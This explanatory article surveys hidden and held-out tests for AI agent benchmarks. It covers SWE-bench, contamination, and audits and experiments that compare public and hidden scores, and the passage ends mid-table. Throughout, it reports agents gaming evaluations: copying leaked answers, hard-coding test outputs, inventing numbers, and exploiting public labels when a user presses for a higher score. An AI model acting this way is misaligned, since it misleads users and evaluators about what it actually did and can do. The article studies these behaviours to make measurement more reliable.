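# Held-out and hidden tests for AI agents

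## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act as well as write. At each step it might open a file, run a command or click on a website, then read the result and choose what to do next. Researchers and companies mostly judge agents by giving them a collection of tasks, called a benchmark, and reporting the share they complete. Many of the best-known benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the tasks, and often the solutions and checks too. This makes scores easy to reproduce but also easy to inflate, because an agent can do well on tasks that it or its developers already know without being able to do much else.

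Evaluators respond with a held-out set, which consists of tasks or tests that they keep out of development and use only for scoring. The set is hidden if neither the agent nor its developer can see it. Evaluators can hold back different things, and the differences are easiest to see on a single task.

### One repair, from issue to score

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a function called `kernS` that turns text into a mathematical expression. At one point it crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it used a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. A user reported the crash on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, and a SymPy contributor fixed it. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) made this repair one of 2,294 tasks in a benchmark built from such repairs in 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which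 presents a cleaned-up selection of 500 of these tasks, gives the `kernS` repair as an example of a good task.

The instruction is the text of the bug report, a few lines of code that trigger the crash. The environment is an installed copy of the SymPy code from just before the fix. Codebases in the SymPy tasks average about 1,700 files and 678,000 lines.

A model cannot use those files without a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts, carries out its commands and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together. The harness can greatly affect the score. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, OpenAI found GPT-4 listed at 2.7% with an early harness that only retrieved text for it, and at 28.3% with a better one. In the original 2023 SWE-bench experiments,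 a search program picked out some files and the model wrote its repair in one attempt, with no loop of commands and results. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

An agent today would probably search for `kernS`, run the failing example, find the path on which `kern` never gets a value, edit the code and run the example again. The harness can log all of this in a transcript, but the score usually depends on the final state of the environment, which for `kernS` is the edited code. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, but the result depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

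The validator, the program that decides whether the result counts as a success, then does the following:

1. It resets SymPy to the version before the fix and installs it.
2. It adds the tests that the human contributor wrote along with the original fix.
3. It applies the agent's changes. If they do not apply cleanly, it tries to mend their formatting, and if that fails too the score is 0.
4. It runs the tests and reads from the log which ones passed.

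The new test for this bug is one line: `assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`. It fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so SWE-bench labels it "fail-to-pass". "Pass-to-pass" tests passed before the fix and must still pass afterward, which catches repairs that break something else; the median task has 51 of them. The validator records the task as resolved only if every test of both kinds passes, and it counts a missing test as a failure. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only tasks in which at least one test went from fail to pass, so every task has a known solution and an agent that changes nothing fails.

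### Completion rate and capability

The completion rate is the average of these recorded results. Suppose an evaluator runs N tasks with k attempts at each, and writes sᵢⱼ = 1 if attempt j at task i passes the validator and 0 if it does not. Then

C = (1 / Nk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Some reports use other summaries of the same attempts, and the choice can change the headline result considerably. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task, independently at each attempt, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts (pass^3) and about a 98% chance of succeeding on at least one (pass@3). Repeating attempts is also expensive. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) estimated that one pass through the whole of SWE-bench could cost over $8,000 at a cap of $4 per task, and noted that agent evaluations rarely include error bars. When they reran published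 agents five times, many of the published scores were higher than the best of the five runs.

Capability, unlike C, is the ability to do unseen work of the same kind. For `kernS`, that might be small repairs to Python libraries. If D is the whole range of such repairs, each weighted by how often it comes up, an agent's capability is its chance of success on a repair drawn at random from D. C is a good estimate of that chance when the benchmark tasks resemble random draws from D and nothing about the agent depends on which tasks were drawn. Under those conditions, with 500 tasks and a true success rate of 80%, C has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

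Public tasks put the second condition at risk. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. A table that pairs each SWE-bench bug report with its published fix would resolve the `kernS` task but could not fix a new SymPy bug. No serious developer submits a lookup table, but milder versions are much harder to spot.

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) defines evaluation overfitting as good performance in an evaluation without good performance in the "target distribution", the range of conditions the evaluation is supposed to represent (D, above). The paper does not treat specialisation as bad in itself. An agent that repairs Python well and JavaScript badly suits its purpose if its users only need Python. It is overfitted if it repairs the benchmark's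 Python bugs but fails on other Python bugs. The paper also stresses that overfitting doesn't require dishonesty, since well-intentioned designers still use what they know about a test when making design choices.

A completion rate can also understate an agent's ability. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on a cleaned-up subset. Some of the rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose within each band of difficulty, as one would expect if the original set contained tasks that no agent could fairly pass.

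According to Anthropic, scores on that cleaned-up selection rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. It is unclear from the scores alone how much of this gain came from greater capability. OpenAI, which had created the selection, later stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the scores increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training.

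### Hidden tests, hidden tasks and private seeds

People use the word "hidden" loosely. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on an automated repair system, describes SWE-bench as having a hidden test suite. The tests are hidden only in the sense that the harness does not show them to the agent during the run. The agent's developer can read them, because Jimenez and colleagues put every task, with its tests and its human solution, into a file that anyone can download.

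For `kernS`, even the first half of that gives very little protection, because the test uses the same expression as the user's bug report. A patch that checks for the exact text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, returns the expected answer and leaves the fault in place would pass both the new test and the old ones. OpenAI's annotators gave this test their best rating, but they were rating whether it would reject valid repairs, not whether it would accept bad ones.

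**Hidden tests within a known task** would catch that patch. The evaluator publishes the bug report and the code but keeps some further checks secret, such as whether `kernS` also handles `(3*y)/(y+2)`. The special-case patch now fails and a real repair passes. However, the developer still knows that the task is `kernS` and can spend a month on it. Secret checks also give less protection the more they resemble the visible ones. A video-game-playing contest gave entrants two levels of each game and scored them on three secret ones, and *General Video Game AI* (2018) reports that two learning algorithms did outstandingly on one secret level because it was very similar to a level they had trained on.

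With **hidden tasks**, the developer knows that the evaluation consists of Python repairs but never sees the bug report, the code or the tests. The `kernS` bug can no longer be a hidden task, because its fix has been on GitHub for years. An evaluator would need a comparable fault in code that developers have not seen, such as a crash in the formula parser of a company's private software. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a harder successor to SWE-bench, uses hidden tasks on a large scale. It has 731 public tasks, 276 from the private code of start-up companies, and another 858 that mirror the public ones but come from different projects. It holds back those 858 to test for overfitting later. If an agent did much better on the 731 than on the 858, that would suggest it was familiar with the public set.

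With a **private seed** the evaluator can publish nearly everything. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a program, and the evaluator releases a program that generates tasks but keeps secret the seed used for scoring. A simple generator for `kernS` might choose the letter and the numbers in the expression, so that one seed yields `(2*x)/(x-1)` and another `(5*a)/(a+3)`. A better one might plant the same sort of fault, a variable that never gets a value on one path, in a different function each time. Developers can make as many practice instances as they like and still do not know which ones will count. (Video games that build a fresh level from each seed work the same way.)

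Whiteson and colleagues called an arrangement of this type an open methodology. Their example is a simulated helicopter that must hover in a wind whose speed changes from trial to trial, so memorising one wind speed does not help. An agent can still be tuned to the generator itself, which they regarded as harmless only if the generator covers the target distribution. The simple `kernS` generator does not cover that distribution. A patch that recognises the general shape of its expressions would pass every instance and might well fail on the next formula a SymPy user typed in.

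### Where the practice comes from

Machine learning researchers routinely fit a model on one part of a data set and test it on another. In contests, an organiser keeps the second part hidden from entrants, as the Netflix competition did. Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, made a two-stage version familiar. A public leaderboard shows entrants their standing on part of the test data, and a private leaderboard that uses the rest decides the final ranking.

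Holding out data is not enough to test agents, because a developer with access to the simulator can generate unlimited data and learn everything about it. The organisers of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, a contest for programs that learn by trial and error, therefore varied the environments themselves. *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) describes the redesign as meant to encourage robust learning methods. The scripts that generated the test environments were secret until July 2008, when Tanner released them in *First Dump of the Secret Code* (2008).

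The General Video Game AI competition, first held in 2014, extended this to whole games. Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues explain in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition* that entrants submitted one program to play many games, including some the entrants did not know. The games came in sets of ten. Entrants practised on public sets and could submit repeatedly to a secret validation set for a provisional ranking, but their programs played the final test set only after the deadline. According to *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), each round's test games became practice games for the next, so the organisers had to keep making new ones.

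Whiteson and colleagues noted that a drawback of secret environments is the need for a neutral third party to run the test. That is manageable in a contest where everyone is scored at about the same time, but they thought it probably infeasible for comparing agents over the years, because the environments would have to stay secret the whole time.

### What public tasks are still for

Developers building an agent need tasks that it fails, and Anthropic advises them to begin with 20 to 50 simple ones taken from real failures. A hidden set that returns a single percentage is of little use at this stage because it doesn't show why the agent failed. If the agent fails on `kernS`, its developer needs to read the transcript to find out whether the model misread the bug report, the harness cut off the file or SymPy never installed properly.

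An agent may also fail because the task is flawed. When a leading model fails all of a hundred attempts at a task, Anthropic usually suspects a broken task before an incapable agent. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found tests that required a script to be in a particular location, which the instructions might not have mentioned.

Outsiders find many such faults when they can see the tasks. For its cleaned-up selection, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and threw out 68.3% of them. That was probably too strict, as OpenAI concedes, because an objection from any one of three reviewers was enough to remove a task. This review was possible only because the original tasks, tests and solutions were public. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, after the leading pass rate on its 731 public tasks had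 climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Outsiders cannot check SWE-Bench Pro's 858 held-out tasks this way, so their creators have to find any mistakes themselves.

Comparing agents also depends on shared material. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier results that could be fairly compared across nine benchmarks and nine models. Only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the models using the same harness. The researchers ran 21,730 attempts themselves with common evaluation software, for about $40,000, and published the logs. In those logs, they found that one harness for an airline customer-service benchmark had been leaking data to the agent. They dropped its results, which had not looked unusual until then.

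## How a public score can rise without the capability

As with the leaking airline harness, an agent's score can rise because the agent gets a task's solution, or control over its grading, in a way the evaluator did not intend. The model may have seen the solution in training, or the agent may find it online during the run. A developer may build knowledge of the published tasks into the harness. The evaluation may leave answers or grading files where the agent can access them. Hidden tasks prevent only some of these problems.

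### Solutions in the training data

Developers train language models on large collections of text and code from the web. If a collection includes SymPy's GitHub pages, the model may have seen the `kernS` bug report together with the contributor's fix. It might then reproduce the fix, or recall enough to open the right file first. This can happen without the developer intending it or knowing about it. Outsiders will also find it hard to spot, because an agent that remembers the fix still opens files, edits code and runs tests.

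Some answers are so well known that almost any model will have been trained on them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering problems. The agent had to produce a short sorting network for 16 inputs, a fixed list of comparisons that puts any 16 items in order. It submitted a published network of 60 comparisons and got full marks. Its transcript shows no search for a network, although the task was meant to measure that kind of search.

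Keeping this task secret would not have helped, because the network is famous independently of the task. Hidden tasks protect against memorised solutions only when the solutions are also new to the model.

### Solutions found online during the run

An agent with web access can look up a solution that its model never learned. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found agents doing this on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges in which an agent proves success by submitting a secret string called a flag. In one run, GPT-5 found a published walkthrough of the challenge and submitted the flag printed there. Such cases were rare on this benchmark. NIST identified three for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models it tested.

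It is much more common when the questions come from well-known exams. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that answer a question by searching the web and reading pages over many steps. They ran one of these, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions and sorted what it found into three levels:

- links to sites that host benchmark data or exam questions
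- pages with the text or source of the question but no answer
- pages with both the question and its correct answer

Only the last of these clearly helped. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent opened a page with the answer. It got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the others. Dropping the leaked questions would lower its overall score by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Links to suspicious sites did not reliably indicate inflated scores, since the agent scored higher on questions with such links on four benchmarks and lower on two.

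The highest score inflation that Wang and colleagues report is about 4 percentage points, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The agent scored 24.83% on all 149 and 20.78% on those where its searches turned up no suspicious links. However, it found an explicit answer for only 3 questions, which could account for at most 2 points of the gap. The rest may be because the two groups of questions differed in difficulty, though Wang and colleagues assume they did not.

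Leakage can be common and still inflate a score only slightly. On 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much.

Hidden tasks work well here as long as the solution isn't online in some other form. Shao and colleagues found an agent on SWE-Bench Pro that searched a software project's public history, found the human-written fix and submitted it. Blocking internet access would stop this, but many agents need to search the web to do their work. Limiting which sites they can search helps only partly. One commercial agent that seems to rely on restricted medical sources such as PubMed, a database of research articles, found no leaked answers to the licensing questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark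 built from PubMed articles.

### A harness written around the published tasks

Developers can also use what they know about a benchmark when they write the harness, even if the model has never seen any of its tasks. The clearest example is from 2024 and involves WebArena, which tests agents on 812 tasks, such as posting a question in a forum about New York. The tasks are set on working copies of websites, including Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. An agent called STeP led the leaderboard with 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 percentage points ahead of its nearest rival.

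Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP used policies, which are fixed procedures for one kind of job, written for the benchmark's own tasks. Several Reddit tasks involve visiting a user's profile, for example, and STeP had a policy that added `/user/` and the person's name to the site's address. The model then doesn't have to click through pages to find the profile, but the policy stops working as soon as the site changes how it builds addresses.

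Small weaknesses of this kind add up because one task may call policies dozens of times. If each call independently has a 98% chance of working, the chance that 24 calls all work is about 62%.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that STeP's developers had a different aim from WebArena's. STeP's developers wanted policies that an agent could combine to carry out a fixed set of tasks known in advance, and the design suits that purpose. But the score is misleading as an estimate of how well STeP would do on websites in general, and a developer choosing an agent from the leaderboard might well read it that way.

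Nobody knows how much of the 35.8% depended on the policies. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to do drastically worse on unfamiliar websites but did not test this. STeP's evaluation also left out eight tasks and counted some failures as successes, which would tend to raise the score. But the copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post, so running several posting tasks in a row makes failures more likely, whatever the agent's ability.

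Kapoor and colleagues consider this sort of overfitting much more serious than contamination, because a developer can program knowledge of the test directly into the agent. A model that has seen a solution in training may not remember it. Hidden tasks help to the extent that they differ from the public ones. STeP's profile policy would still work for a hidden task on the same copy of Reddit, but it would probably be useless on a site the developers had never seen.

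### Access to answers or grading files

Sometimes the evaluation itself supplies the answers. The harness that leaked data in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard came from the official files of TAU-bench, the airline customer-service benchmark. It gave the model worked examples to learn from, and these included real test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after spending about $1,000 on the runs. The model had done nothing unusual, because the examples were in the instructions that the harness gave it.

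In other cases the agent finds the material while working. Shao and colleagues describe a SWE-Bench Pro task whose environment contained the repaired code and the tests that should have been out of reach. The agent read both, ran the tests and submitted the human-written repair. NIST points out that being able to write and run code gives agents many new ways to find solutions the evaluator did not intend. A realistic software task needs a file system and a command line, so the evaluator has to check everything the agent can reach through them.

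An agent can read answers left in its working folder whether the task is public or hidden. Keeping the validator and its data where the agent cannot read or change them prevents this.

### Reading the logs

A completion rate does not distinguish solved tasks from copied answers, but transcripts often do. Kapoor and colleagues therefore searched the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find behaviour a researcher has described in writing. After excluding the airline benchmark, they had 1,634 transcripts from three others: AssistantBench (research questions on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers).

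On AssistantBench, some agents searched for the benchmark itself instead of solving the task. In eight cases an agent found the correct answer, either in the benchmark's data on the website Hugging Face or in a research paper online. The agents did not always use the answers they found. In one run Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued without the answer, and in another GPT-4.1 decided to solve the task itself.

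Agents took different shortcuts on CORE-Bench, where the task is to run a paper's code and report the results. When the code would not run, one agent guessed the results from what it knew about the methods. Another wrote made-up numbers into the program. Agents on SciCode likewise hard-coded values to get past the tests. A validator that checks the work more thoroughly might prevent these shortcuts. Hiding the tasks would not, because an agent can guess or invent a plausible result on a task it has never seen.

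Eight leaked answers could not have changed the overall results much, though the count includes only cases that the language model flagged. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of its flags by hand and found that between 87% and 100% were right, but these samples concerned other behaviour, such as failing to follow instructions. They did not check for cases that the model missed. They also used the public part of AssistantBench. The official leaderboard uses a private set, so agents tested there should be less likely to find the answers online.

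Reading every log by hand takes too long, and NIST warns that spot checks can miss infrequent cheating. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should routinely analyse logs.

### Exposure, use and misleading credit

A suspicious log entry does not by itself show that a score is wrong. Shao and colleagues start from a condition they call protocol validity, under which a score is evidence of a capability only if the agent needs that capability to earn it. They then distinguish three findings that an auditor could easily confuse.

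**Exposure** means that the evaluation made score-relevant information or control reachable by mistake. **Use** means that the agent drew on it, whether it stumbled on the information, went looking for it or built something to take advantage of it. **Misleading credit** means that the resulting score overstates the capability. These findings can come apart, as four cases from the paper show:

| Case | Exposure | Use | Misleading credit |
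| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent submits a published sorting network and gets full marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent could read the expected results of a database task but writes a real solution | Yes | No | No |
| Agent reads a held-out file that has no effect on its submission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent submits an empty chapter summary and gets full marks | Yes | No | Yes |

The empty summary comes from a benchmark called WildClawBench. The agent did not cheat. It read the chapter and stopped, and the scoring program gave it a perfect score even though its own check had marked the submission as invalid. An agent can also earn a misleading score while following every rule. If a task measures how fast a program runs and uses the same input for the warm-up and the timed run, the program can store its answer during the warm-up and look it up during the timed run. Storing results is an ordinary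 way to speed up software, but here it means the timer no longer measures the calculation.

To measure how much a shortcut adds, Shao and colleagues define a gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score obtained with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. One of their constructed tests required a program that identifies which variables in a data set cause which others. The data generator happened to list causes before their effects. A program that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, so G = 0.621.

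Calculating G requires a fair comparison, such as a second run with the shortcut removed. Without one, an auditor can still report exposure, use and misleading credit, but not the size of the inflation. G also covers only the affected runs. If a shortcut inflates a share p of all runs by an average of G, it raises the benchmark's average score by p × G. For example, an average gap of 0.8 in 5% of runs would add 4 percentage points.

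### The HackDetect audit

Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, a procedure that looks for these problems in finished runs. For each run, it keeps the task description, the transcript, the submission and the grading record. A filter picks out passages that might matter, and a language model, GPT-5.5 by default, judges each one. The judge can open the saved files but cannot run anything. It must cite evidence for each finding, and a separate check rejects evidence that is not in the records. The researchers calculate G from recorded scores rather than having the judge estimate it.

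An audit of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks found the highest rates on Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of scientific research tasks (67.0%), and AutoLab (66.7%). These two rates measure different things.

For Frontier Science, the researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 960 times in total and audited the 494 runs that passed. HackDetect flagged 331 of them, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the task and copied its solution. That is 67.0% of the passing runs and about 34% of all runs. For AutoLab, the figure means that 24 of 36 tasks had an exposure. Some agents never used the exposure, including the one that wrote a real solution to the database task.

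No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%. Across the whole audit, HackDetect flagged 431 runs, or 18%. This share is not an average for the field, because it depends on which benchmarks and runs the researchers chose. Frontier Science accounted for 331 of the 431 flagged runs, and without it the share falls to about 5%. For five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the researchers audited only runs they had already picked out as suspicious.

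HackDetect flagged only three of the 981 audited runs on the team's internal evaluation suites, whose tasks are unpublished. Keeping the tasks private may explain the low count, but the suites also differ from the public benchmarks in subject matter and construction.

The inflation figures come from an even smaller selection. Shao and colleagues had a fair comparison in five cases:

| Case | G |
| --- | --- |
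| Empty summary with full marks on WildClawBench | 1.00 |
| Gap in the anti-cheating check on an EdgeBench task | 0.859 |
| Hidden targets worked out from repeated feedback on an EdgeBench task | 0.835 |
| Constructed test in which variable order gave away the causes | 0.621 |
| Solutions copied from source papers on Frontier Science | 0.447 |

This is the source of the paper's range of 0.45 to 1.00. EdgeBench's creators reported its two cases while they were building the benchmark. All five cases are in the table because someone already knew that a shortcut had worked, so large gaps are unsurprising. The cases show how wrong a single score can be, but not how often scores are that wrong.

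The Frontier Science comparison also does not isolate the effect of finding the source paper. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850, and other runs averaged 0.403. The lower-scoring group may have been weaker in other ways, in which case the paper itself added less than the 0.447 difference.

All of the rates depend on the judge's accuracy. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. If it made errors at the same rate on all 494 runs, the true share of copied solutions would be over 80%, so 67.0% may well be too low. On a benchmark with few copied solutions, errors could make the rate too high. Wrongly flagging one genuine run in 20 would produce a rate of about 5% where there was no cheating, and DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, had a rate of 4.5%. The judge agreed with people on all 21 hand-labelled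 runs from another benchmark, MLS-Bench, but Shao and colleagues report no such check for DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 also produced 283 of the Frontier Science runs, so if the researchers used the default judge there, GPT-5.5 was judging its own solutions.

Even a perfect judge would miss some inflation, because it can only work from the records, and a remembered answer leaves no search or file access in them. In three of the 53 hand-labelled runs, the agent answered from memory without using any tools, and HackDetect flagged none of the three.

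## Experiments that compare visible and hidden scores

Instead of reading logs, an evaluator can subtract an agent's score on hidden tests from its score on comparable tests it can see. The difference is called the public-hidden gap. A large gap means that the visible score overstates how well the agent does on the hidden tests, but it does not show why. Two experiments from 2026 produced large gaps in different ways. In one, agents wrote large programs and checked them against visible tests. In the other, agents trained prediction models while the answers to the public test were in the same folder.

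### Visible features, hidden combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 programs to write from scratch. The tasks' reference versions, which are finished programs supplied with the tasks, range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON (a common data format) to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. For each program, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, which it can run as it revises its work.

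The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database program, separate tests check whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might require all three in a single query. The specification states that users will combine features like this, so the hidden tests add no new requirements, and the reference version passes both sets. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues then calculate

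Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of hidden ones. Unlike the gap G, which compares scores on one task with and without a shortcut, Δ compares two different sets of tests.

The agents were Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenCode (with several other models). An outer search program repeatedly prompted the agent for improvements and selected which version to build on. Zhao and colleagues report 2,046 runs, although their counts for the three agents add up to 1,912.

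Visible scores were close to 100% almost everywhere. Claude Code's visible scores were nearly the same with each of three search programs, but its hidden scores were about 43 to 48 points lower. The resulting programs failed roughly half of the hidden tests, although they looked nearly finished on the visible ones. Longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap.

The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But length is a weak predictor of the gap for any single run, because it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

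Some of this growth may come from having fewer visible tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, while tasks over 25,000 lines average 54 for 45,600 lines, a drop from about ten tests per thousand lines to about one. An agent that writes a kernel gets much less feedback on each part of its work, so the gap would probably be larger even in an honest attempt.

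### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track, and one of their runs is a clear example. Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search program selected the version with the higher visible score.

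Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature separately and the features failed to work together. In one database program, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join, because the two parts had no shared record of column names. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues agree that this was not deliberate but still count the 65-point gap as reward hacking, because the agent had optimised for individual features and the visible score overstated what it had built. That use of the term is defensible, but it means that Δ measures unfinished work as well as gaming, and mostly unfinished work if deliberate exploits are rare.

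Some gap would exist even if an agent never looked at the visible tests. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time, each visible test checks one feature, and each hidden test checks four together. If the failures are independent, the program passes about 95% of the visible tests and 81% of the hidden ones, so the gap Δ is about 14 points.

A real compiler has a gap of about this size. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and its developers checked it against a different collection of tests. Zhao and colleagues later ran it on SpecBench, where it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid C programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues attribute the 14.5-point gap to the developers' test collection, which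 contained only valid programs. The gap cannot come from gaming the visible tests, because nobody had tuned the compiler to them. Agents working alone with one of the search programs had a median gap of 55 points on the same task. Some of the 40-point difference may come from gaming, but these agents were probably also worse at building a compiler. Agents whose compilers did not work at all had a gap of zero, because they failed both sets of tests.

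Bug repairs show a similar baseline. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, used one system to write patches for 449 bugs and another to write a test for each bug from its report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests written by human developers. The patching system had not seen the generated tests, so it could not have gamed them. The researchers then let the model revise the unsuccessful patches, or sometimes the tests, until the two agreed. Another 22 patches passed this way, of which 14 (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. The higher failure rate could mean that the model was fitting its patches to the tests, or that the remaining bugs were harder. The researchers did not try to separate weak patches from weak tests.

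Reading the code can show whether an agent that failed a hidden test had cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming-contest problems along with test files that they could read and edit, and held back some of the tests. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. On inspection, seven were reward hacks, such as hard-coded answers, three used rules of thumb that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The sample is too small to give a general rate, but it shows that failing a hidden test is weak evidence of cheating. Three more programs passed all the visible and hidden tests using a rule of thumb that does not solve the problem in general.

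Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, likewise warn against treating every such failure as a hack. They built an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can edit both the file with the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. The model can pass the check with a wrong answer only by tampering with one of these files, so comparing them before and after the run reveals every hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes a way to plant detectable exploits of this kind in other environments.

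Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. This should shrink the gap between visible and hidden scores if agents can integrate features but had no reason to. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, a drop equal to about three of that task's 11 hidden tests. It rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. The most likely explanation for those tasks is that the agents could not build what the specification required.

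Good scores on unseen tests do not guarantee that the agent did what its user wanted. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two agents to rebuild an interactive web table as a library that other programmers could reuse. In 12 of 18 runs, the agents could run a suite of 222 tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The 11 runs that used the suite scored 221 or 222. The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library, but in seven of these runs the page contained its own copy of at least one major feature, and the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the unused library code, the scores did not change. Further hidden tests on the same page would presumably have passed too. The six runs without access to the suite scored 148 to 189, but all produced real, if incomplete, libraries.

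### Public answers and a demanding user

People often supervise a coding agent by watching one score and asking for a higher one. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do under this kind of supervision when they can access the answers used to compute the score.

In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a program that predicts people's income bracket from census records. They got 600 training records and 200 public evaluation records, both with the correct answers. The researchers kept another 200 records hidden. After each round, a simulated user reported the accuracy on the public records and asked for higher accuracy, with a target of 95%. Each agent did five runs of up to ten rounds. In all ten runs, the agent used the public answers and reached 100% public accuracy, while hidden accuracy averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 first did this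 after 1.4 rounds on average and Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

One of GPT-5.4's programs shows where the 19-point gap came from. It trained an ordinary model, but if the evaluation file had a column of answers, it copied that column instead of using the model's predictions. The hidden score of about 81% is therefore probably close to what the agents could achieve without copying. The instructions said that the answers were in the file and did not forbid using them, though they did ask for a program that trains a classifier.

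The main experiment, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks from Kaggle competitions that involve tables, text or images. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, making 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. GPT-5 mini screened the code from every round, and GPT-5.4 examined what it flagged. They found 403 runs, or 30%, in which the agent exploited the public answers. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the paper's rates for each model family fit 403.) Agents exploited the answers on all 34 tasks, and only Llama 3.3 70B never did. The GPT models did so in 61% of their runs, mostly by copying the answers. The Claude models did so in 27%, mostly by adding the answers to their training data. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because when people labelled a sample of 214 rounds, they found that GPT-5.4 had missed 15 cases of exploitation and wrongly reported only two.

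Chen and colleagues judged exploitation from the code because the same behaviour can produce almost any gap between public and hidden scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers on a task about writing out Russian text in full and got a public score of 1.00 and a hidden score of 0.97. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the answers on a task about locating characters in old Japanese documents and got a public score of 1.00 and a hidden score of 0.00. The gaps differed mainly because Sonnet's program still worked well without the answers and Opus's did not work at all.

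To see how the user's tone affected this, the researchers reran three tasks with four agents, which gives 12 runs for each tone:

| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging | 3 of 12 | 19.7 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.2 |
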